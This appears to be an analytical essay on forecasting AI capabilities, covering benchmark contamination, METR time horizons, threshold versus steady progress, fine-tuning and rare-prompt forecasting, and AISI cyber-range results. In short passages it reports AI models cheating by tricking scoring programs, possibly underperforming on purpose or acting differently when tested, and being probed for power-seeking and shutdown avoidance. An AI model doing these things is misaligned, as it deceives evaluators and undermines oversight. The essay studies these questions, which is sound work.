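To test for weak elicitation, testers can keep the AI model fixed and put more work into prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. If the score rises, the earlier plateau was not a limit of the model. If it doesn't, a real limit is more likely, but the testers may still have missed something. AI models may also behave differently when a task appears to be a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a review of GPT-5's reasoning that found deliberate underperformance unlikely.

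### Leaked answers

Leaked test answers raise an AI model's score without improving its ability. A model that can solve 30% of a test's questions on its own will score about 53% if a third of the answers are in its training text and it has memorised them all. The score rises when developers start training on the leaked text and then levels off, so on a plot it looks like a one-time jump in ability. If more answers leak each year, the rise can look like steady progress.

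A comparison with new questions can separate the two explanations. In this invented example, the new questions cover the same subjects as the old ones:

| AI model | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before the old answers were online | 40% | 40% |
| Trained afterwards | 70% | 50% |

The score rose by 30 points on the old questions but by only 10 on the new ones. The earlier model scored the same on both sets, so the new questions are not simply harder. With 100 questions in each set, the standard error of the later model's 20-point gap is about 7 points. With 14 questions in each, it would be about 18, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

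METR's tasks are open to this objection. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's original tasks longer than a minute, have public solutions. METR used 46 groups of related HCAST tasks, and Witkin could identify 35 of them. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without public solutions.

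Witkin concludes that the public solutions must have inflated the results. But their availability shows only that AI models could have memorised the answers, not whether they did or how much it helped. METR's update of November 2026 is some evidence against a large effect. If memorised answers had driven the trend, we would expect the horizon to have stalled or fallen once METR added new tasks, but the reported horizon rose to about a work week. This inference assumes that the solutions to the new tasks were not also public.

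An AI model can also cheat during the test, for example by tricking the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR found many cases of cheating when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. Testers who look only at the final score would count them as successes.

### Training for the test

Developers can raise a score without leaked answers if they know what kind of task to train on. *How to game the METR plot* observes that most frontier progress in 2025 was between time horizons of one and four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, and most HCAST tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. AI companies were working on both anyway, so they could have raised their models' horizons without intending to.

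A few tasks can make a large difference to a model's time horizon. A commenter on the post notes that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, although Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long. On a set of 170 tasks, that gap is eight or nine tasks. If a model learned to solve that many more by practicing on cybersecurity contests, its horizon could double without the model improving at anything else.

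The post also suggests that METR's logistic formula produces the exponential trend almost automatically. This seems wrong. A METR employee replied with a different formula that fitted the individual AI models badly but gave the same exponential trend, and another commenter got a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. The concern about the choice of tasks is harder to dismiss. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

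Narrow training should produce steep progress on the tasks developers train for and much less on others, so testers can check whether the same trend appears elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this with nine existing benchmarks. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any area, though the time horizon for self-driving cars grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year. These results are evidence against the trend being confined to METR's own tasks, but weaker evidence of a single general ability, because companies may have trained for each area separately.

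METR has since tested work that is harder to practise because no program can check it. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models are much weaker at this work than at coding, but METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

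### Success rates inside AI companies

Benchmark tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that make them easier. METR noted that in its own tasks, a program can score every result, no other people or agents are involved, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the environment seldom changes while the AI model works. METR also rated how messy its longer tasks were, and Witkin notes that no model in the original data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

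OpenAI's second report on its researchers, published in November 2026, gives some of the best evidence on real work. The first two rows of the table show how often agents completed tasks without help, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other rows apply METR's formula to those figures, treating tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

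| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, and at that rate would take about 19 months to double. Both estimates come from the same four percentages. The 80% figures are rough because they extrapolate to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups, but they show how much the apparent pace can depend on the required reliability.

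Success also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained AI models. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore look like a change in ability. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and the share of checks rose from 10% to 40%, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix did change, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise. Researchers could also have given better agents harder tasks of the same length, which would have hidden progress. OpenAI could test these explanations by running its March and October agents on the same sample of tasks.

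Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its AI models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company. It says AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision. Because of that definition, and because some of the ratings come from Claude itself, the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

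### Do these figures contradict the forecasts?

Ramez Naam thinks that benchmark scores overstate what AI models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares AI models' 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons their benchmark scores predict. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AI model from any company, the benchmark estimate on 1 September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

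The larger ratios exaggerate the gap between benchmarks and work, because about a factor of four comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models the two companies used. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are fairer comparisons, although their benchmark figures are also estimates. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, and acknowledges the objection that this index may not be the best measure.

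Different definitions of task time could explain much of the remaining gap. METR says that its task times are for someone who knows little or nothing about the project, such as a new employee, and that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI model can do all two-hour work. When METR compared its paid testers with the engineers who maintained a codebase, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on issues from that codebase. Witkin uses this result to argue that METR overstates what AI models can do. The result also means that a task OpenAI counts as 12 minutes for an experienced researcher might count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project well, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between about 2 and 7. OpenAI's September report doesn't specify how well the researcher knows the project.

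Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent for something it doesn't have the permissions or information to do. Like faulty answer keys, such tasks limit the agent's score regardless of its ability. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.5, this divides the 80% horizon by about 7 but the 50% horizon by only 1.6. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. Sorting a sample of the failures by cause would show how much this matters.

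Given these objections, the 33-fold gap doesn't refute the benchmark trend, but Naam is right that forecasters should not read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to a model. How much the gap delays forecast dates depends on whether it is stable. If horizons at work are always 33 times shorter but grow at the same pace, they reach each length about five doublings later, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. If they grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. Seven months of data with a changing mix of tasks can't distinguish these cases, especially since the 50% and 80% horizons point in different directions.

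## Which measurements separate the explanations before a dangerous capability arrives

Suppose testers give an AI model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and it fails every time. One explanation is that the true success rate is 0.3% and rises steadily with each new model. Another is that the rate is zero and will stay zero until training passes a threshold. Both explanations fit the results so far, but they require different preparations.

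### What a run of failures shows

If attempts succeed independently with probability 0.3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74%. Under the threshold explanation, it is 100%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.35 to 1, so 100 failures barely favour the threshold explanation. At the same success rate, the chance of 2,000 failures in a row is about 0.25%, so 2,000 failures would favour the threshold explanation by about 400 to 1. A single genuine success would rule it out.

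| Failures in a row | Probability if the true rate is 0.3% | Probability if it is 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 97% |
| 500 | 22% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 55% |

The last column shows that the 400 to 1 ratio is evidence against a rate of 0.3%, not against steady improvement in general. A forecaster who thinks the rate could just as well be 0.03% learns very little from 2,000 failures.

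The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose the average success rate is 0.3% because the AI model succeeds 10% of the time on 3% of the versions of the task, and never on the rest. Testers who try 2,000 different versions once each still have a 0.25% chance of seeing only failures. If they try ten versions 200 times each, the chance is 74%, because they probably didn't pick any version the model can do. Seeing 2,000 failures therefore favors a threshold by 400 to 1 in the first test, but by only about 1.4 to 1 in the second.

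Attackers may also be able to make more attempts than testers. If each attempt has a 0.03% chance of success, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has no more than a 10% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 28,000 failures in a row.

### Why "not yet learned" does not mean safe

Suppose testers have done enough to be confident the AI model cannot do the task at all. This result is reassuring about the current model but may be a worrying sign about the next one.

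Suppose a developer uses four times as much training compute for each new AI model. In the steady case, the odds of success triple with each model. The success rate then rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, 2.6%, 7.5%, 20% and 42% over the next five models, and careful testers would anticipate the capability. In the threshold case, suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next four orders of magnitude of compute, on a log scale, and that models beyond it succeed 40% of the time. Each fourfold increase then has about a 15% chance of crossing the threshold.

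The next AI model's expected success rate is therefore about 6% if there is a threshold and 0.9% if progress is steady. These figures depend on invented assumptions, and the comparison would reverse if the threshold were known to be far away, but a run of zeros does not show how far away it is. The current model's 2,000 failures made it look harmless, but they also make it more likely that the capability will arrive suddenly.

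### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Forecasters need a measurement that changes before the score from ordinary prompting does. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found one in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) by fine-tuning weak AI models, which means training them further on the task itself. Fine-tuned models began to score above chance at a higher pretraining loss than prompted models did, and more fine-tuning data moved that point further towards weaker models.

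They described the score with a formula much like the threshold η in Du and colleagues' work, except that the tipping point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

Here L is pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, and the researchers estimate A, k, α and C from the fine-tuned models. To predict the loss at which an AI model will start to do the task without fine-tuning, they then extrapolate D down from a few hundred examples or more to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt.

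To test this, Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the predictions with checkpoints of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted tipping point was within 0.1 loss of the true one. They then removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit to see how early the prediction would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with 4.3 times less training compute than the first model to pass the tipping point used.

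Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, according to the finding by Whitfill and others. If it still does, the lead in compute converts to months as follows:

| Benchmark | Lead in training compute | Months at fourfold a year | Months at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 | 16 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 | 15 |
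| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 | 9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 6 | 7 |

A year's warning would be valuable, but the table is optimistic because its leads depend on compute growing smoothly. A developer might make its next training run ten times as large as the last, which is beyond the range of all four predictions. Testing checkpoints during the run would help, since a checkpoint a quarter of the way through has used only a quarter of the run's compute. The predictions were also less reliable than the leads suggest. On GSM8K, one fit failed even though another with less compute succeeded.

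For large AI models, a error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models and APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, they predicted a tipping point 0.15 below the loss of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 in loss would be nearly a threefold error in size. Nobody has checked the prediction, because Meta did not train a larger model on the same data.

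The APPS scores also fit steady improvement. The two smaller LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of the problems and the largest solved 0.16%. A straight line through these scores on Hu and colleagues' axes gives about 0.5% at 325 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues expect the score only to begin rising at that size, so the two forecasts would differ clearly only for larger models.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the tipping point. It may speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability the model already had. In the second case, the original score of zero reflected an elicitation gap, not a threshold. The distinction hardly matters for a developer that publishes its models' weights, because attackers can fine-tune the model too. Such a developer should treat the fine-tuned score as the model's ability.

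The method requires a few hundred worked examples, which testers may not have or want to create for dangerous tasks. Snell and colleagues also warn that it may fail for agents that must combine many skills, and for models trained in other ways, such as on a stronger model's outputs. The table's leads are based only on pretraining compute, so an ability gained through reinforcement learning could appear sooner than the table implies.

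### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst prompts

A developer may also want to know whether the current AI model will do something after release that it never did in testing. A test can miss rare behavior because it might use 1,000 prompts while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk by extrapolating from the worst prompts in the test.

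For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the AI model shows the behaviour, even if it usually doesn't. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Using a result from the statistics of extremes, they assume that for large n

log(−log Q(n)) = constant − s log n,

where s is a positive constant. They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n. The axes are the same as in PassUntil, but the number of prompts replaces the size of the AI model.

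For example, suppose Q is 0.01% for one prompt in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000. Then −log Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, Q will be about 0.6% for one prompt in 10,000 and 2% for one in 100,000. A developer that tested only 1,000 prompts and saw none that worked reliably could still expect some users to find prompts twenty times as effective as the best ones in the test.

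Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated prompts for each. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 prompts in the test and 90,000 in the simulated release, 86% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

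Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular piece of text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. They also used multiple-choice questions to forecast how often an AI model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, but answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

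Small probabilities add up even if no prompt is reliably dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The method is most useful for testing the version of the steady-improvement explanation in which success is concentrated in a few prompts. It assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test. Attackers who learn from their failures break that assumption, which Jones and colleagues did not test. The method also doesn't predict what the next AI model will be able to do. In most of their experiments, the model already had the ability but usually refused to use it, so a score of zero in such a test may reflect refusal rather than inability. To measure ability, testers have to switch the safeguards off.

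### Counting steps in a cyberattack

On a long task, testers can measure how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished it in ten attempts but completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts.

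Forecasters could have used the step count to anticipate these first successes. If every step is equally hard, and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies about a 95% chance of success at each step. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is then 0.953³², or about 22%, and ten failures in a row would happen about 9% of the time. By this reasoning, a forecaster who saw Opus 4.6's ten failures should have expected a complete attack very soon. An average of 22 steps implies a 46% chance of finishing, so three successes in ten are roughly as expected.

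An AI model that completes the first 16 steps every time and never the 17th also averages 16, but has no chance of finishing. If the steps were equally hard, attempts should end at points spread over the whole attack, rather than all at the same step. Testers who publish only the average leave out where each attempt ended, which is the information that best separates the explanations.

Models do sometimes get stuck at a particular stage. An early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so its failure doesn't show whether it could attack industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and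 The Last Ones in six of ten.

Both ranges had weak defences and a route that the designers had left open. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with many recommended defences and no route deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and its two successors succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) lists 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

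Steady improvement could produce this result, even though it looks like a threshold. With 23 successes in 23 runs, the true success rate is probably above 88%. If Zero Energy were a chain of 32 equally hard steps, a rate that high would require at least 99.6% success at each step. An AI model with 90% success at each step would finish about 3% of the time, and would probably fail ten runs in a row. So a cut in errors per step from 10% to 0.4% could explain the whole change without any new kind of ability, though that is a large improvement for one generation of models.

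AISI also saw the AI models form hypotheses, design experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. The models may have gained a new ability, or the earlier ranges may not have required this behaviour because they contained planted routes. Running GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessors and successors on the separate parts of Zero Energy would help to distinguish these explanations.

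How far the result applies to real attacks is uncertain. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several things that made the test easier. No human defenders responded to the attack, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI points out that a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could all improve the models' results.

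### How forecasts fared when new AI models arrived

The tests of fine-tuning and worst prompts used AI models or prompts that already existed. Forecasts of hacking ability have had a harder test, because testers made the forecasts before the next models came out.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best AI models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks on which the models succeed 80% of the time. Leaving out any single model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5 months. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. The narrow range had shown only that no single past model determined the slope, not that the slope would continue.

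The size of the miss is hard to measure because the test had too few difficult tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

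After the Zero Energy results, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of its new range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Cotra's January forecast for software tasks was also too low.

All of these forecasts were too low, which is a reason to raise the next one. This is weaker evidence for thresholds, because a steady but steeper trend would also have exceeded the forecasts. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models of spring 2026 were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The record is also short and covers only test scores. A forecast of actual damage could have been too high, because the ranges are much easier than defended networks.

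### Choosing the next test

The table shows the result each explanation predicts for a dangerous task that an AI model has so far always failed. "Luck" means that training runs of the same size differ by chance in whether they learn the ability.

| Test | Steady improvement | Hidden threshold | Luck | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of attempts, as in PassUntil | Rare successes | None | None, if this run was unlucky | Few or none |
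| Loss on a correct solution, across AI models | Falls steadily | Flat, then bends | High in some runs, low in others | Falls long before scores rise |
| Steps completed | More with each AI model | Attempts end at the same step | Varies between runs | Attempts end where help is missing |
| Repeated training with new seeds | Similar small rates | All runs fail | Some runs succeed | All runs fail |
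| Fine-tuning on the task | Gradual gain | Gain only near the threshold | Unclear | Large gain from few examples |
| Better prompts and tools | Small gain | No gain | No gain | Success |

No test separates all four explanations. Thousands of attempts can establish steady improvement, but if every attempt fails, the other three explanations remain possible. Trying better prompts and tools is the cheapest next step because it requires no training, and it could show that the model already had the dangerous capability. Repeating the training is the most expensive option.

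The tests in the table concern whether an ability is near. To estimate when it will arrive, forecasters also need to know what drives progress, which they can investigate by comparing AI models with equal compute.

### Testing intervals and safety margins

AI companies' safety policies have to specify how often to test and how early to act. Both choices depend on how fast dangerous capabilities can grow between tests, even if the policy never mentions it.

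Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had two stages of testing, preliminary and comprehensive. It required a comprehensive assessment when effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold since the last one, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Version 3.0 commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps these reports and has rules for their review by outside experts.

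A fourfold interval between full tests makes sense if abilities grow steadily. In the steady example above, an AI model that succeeds 2.6% of the time would reach only 7.5% by the next test. If the ability appears at a threshold, the success rate could jump from zero to 40%, and no interval would prevent that. Shorter intervals would still reduce how far training goes past the threshold, and how long people use the model, before anyone notices.

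When progress speeds up, more of it happens between tests scheduled a fixed number of months apart. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, they would grow only 1.8-fold in six months. At the faster rate, a company has to test about twice as often to keep the amount of progress between tests constant.

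A safety margin means acting before the danger is serious, for instance when success reaches 5% instead of 50%. This gives a developer more time to respond if the curve is steady. In the example, a developer that acts at 7.5% has two more generations of AI models before success reaches 42%. On a threshold curve, the rate passes 5% and 40% in the same step, so the margin adds no time. A margin can still work if it applies to something that changes earlier, such as the fine-tuned score, the number of steps completed or a known precursor inside the model.

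Some company thresholds already depend on forecasts. Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress covers a pace that the company expects as well as one that it observes. In November 2026, Cotra reported that Anthropic had stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The company has to extrapolate to form an expectation, so applying the policy involves choosing between a steady trend and a jump.

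Outside test results can also arrive after the decision to release a model. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking when it launched the model in November 2026. Constantin reports that AISI's results support that rating for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, but AISI published them at least two months after GPT-6 Astra came out. The public versions have safeguards that AISI had switched off, so the delay did not expose the public to everything that AISI measured, but it meant that users' protection depended on OpenAI's own judgement and on the safeguards.

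### Extrapolating or planning for jumps

The case for smooth extrapolation starts from measurements that change smoothly. Loss on the right answer often improves long before the score does, very small success rates can follow a predictable trend, and AI models completed more steps of The Last Ones before any completed the whole attack. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some scores from models with a thousandth of the compute, but those smaller models already scored above chance. For abilities that have not yet appeared, forecasts reach only models with four times the compute.

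A smooth forecast also gives a number and a date, so people can notice when it is wrong. AISI, for example, could see within months that its 4.7-month trend had failed. Someone who says only that a jump could come at any time never has to correct the claim, and gives governments no way to decide which danger to prepare for first.

Wrongly assuming a threshold also causes problems. A developer may hold back useful AI models, including ones that could help defenders find flaws in their own software. Testers may spend their limited time on repeated checks for remote dangers. Less obviously, people who believe in a threshold may dismiss a few successes in thousands of attempts as flukes, although these are the best warning available when a capability improves steadily.

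The case for planning for jumps is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. If a developer publishes an AI model's weights and the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies. Even with a restricted model, companies need time to fix their systems. Gradual improvement is not guaranteed, since Du and colleagues found tipping points in continuous scores and Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed a split between training runs. Forecasters can also apply smooth methods only to abilities that somebody has thought to measure.

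Jumps in capability between releases matter to outsiders even when the underlying progress is smooth. A defender who faces GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate one season and GPT-6 Astra's the next has the same problem whether or not the underlying capability crossed a threshold.

How much effort it is worth putting into separating the explanations depends on the stakes. Suppose, as before, that if there is a threshold, the next AI model has a 15% chance of crossing it, and that a precaution would prevent all of the harm. If the forecaster gives the threshold explanation a 50% probability, the overall chance of a crossing is 7.5%. The table ignores any benefit of the precaution under steady improvement.

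| Probability of the threshold explanation | Chance that the next AI model crosses it | Precaution pays if the harm exceeds its cost by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 13 times |
| 20% | 3% | 33 times |
| 5% | 0.75% | 133 times |

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of the precaution, evidence that lowers the probability from 50% to 5% should change the decision. If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost, the precaution is worth taking in every row, and the developer should take it without waiting for more data. The arguments over smoothness therefore matter most for medium-sized dangers. For the largest ones, the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether the precaution works and what it costs.

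Some policies work well under either explanation. Developers can test checkpoints during training, with fine-tuning and with the safeguards off, and restrict access to a new AI model until the tests are complete. Anthropic restricted access in this way with its limited release of Mythos Preview, which gave selected organisations time to repair their software. These steps cause some delay if progress is steady, but they may provide the only warning of a dangerous capability if it isn't.

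Restricting access doesn't help for long if rivals or publishers of open models soon catch up, so defenders also need to start work before tests detect a dangerous capability. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government body that advises on computer security, urged organisations to reassess their risks immediately. It did so without waiting for evidence of real attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

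Test designers also have to work ahead of AI models. Zero Energy took five months to build, and at METR's latest doubling time the horizon grows about 2.6-fold in five months. A range just beyond the best model's ability when work begins will probably be too easy by the time it is ready. AISI could aim further ahead and score parts of the attack separately, so that the range is informative both before and after a model first completes the attack.
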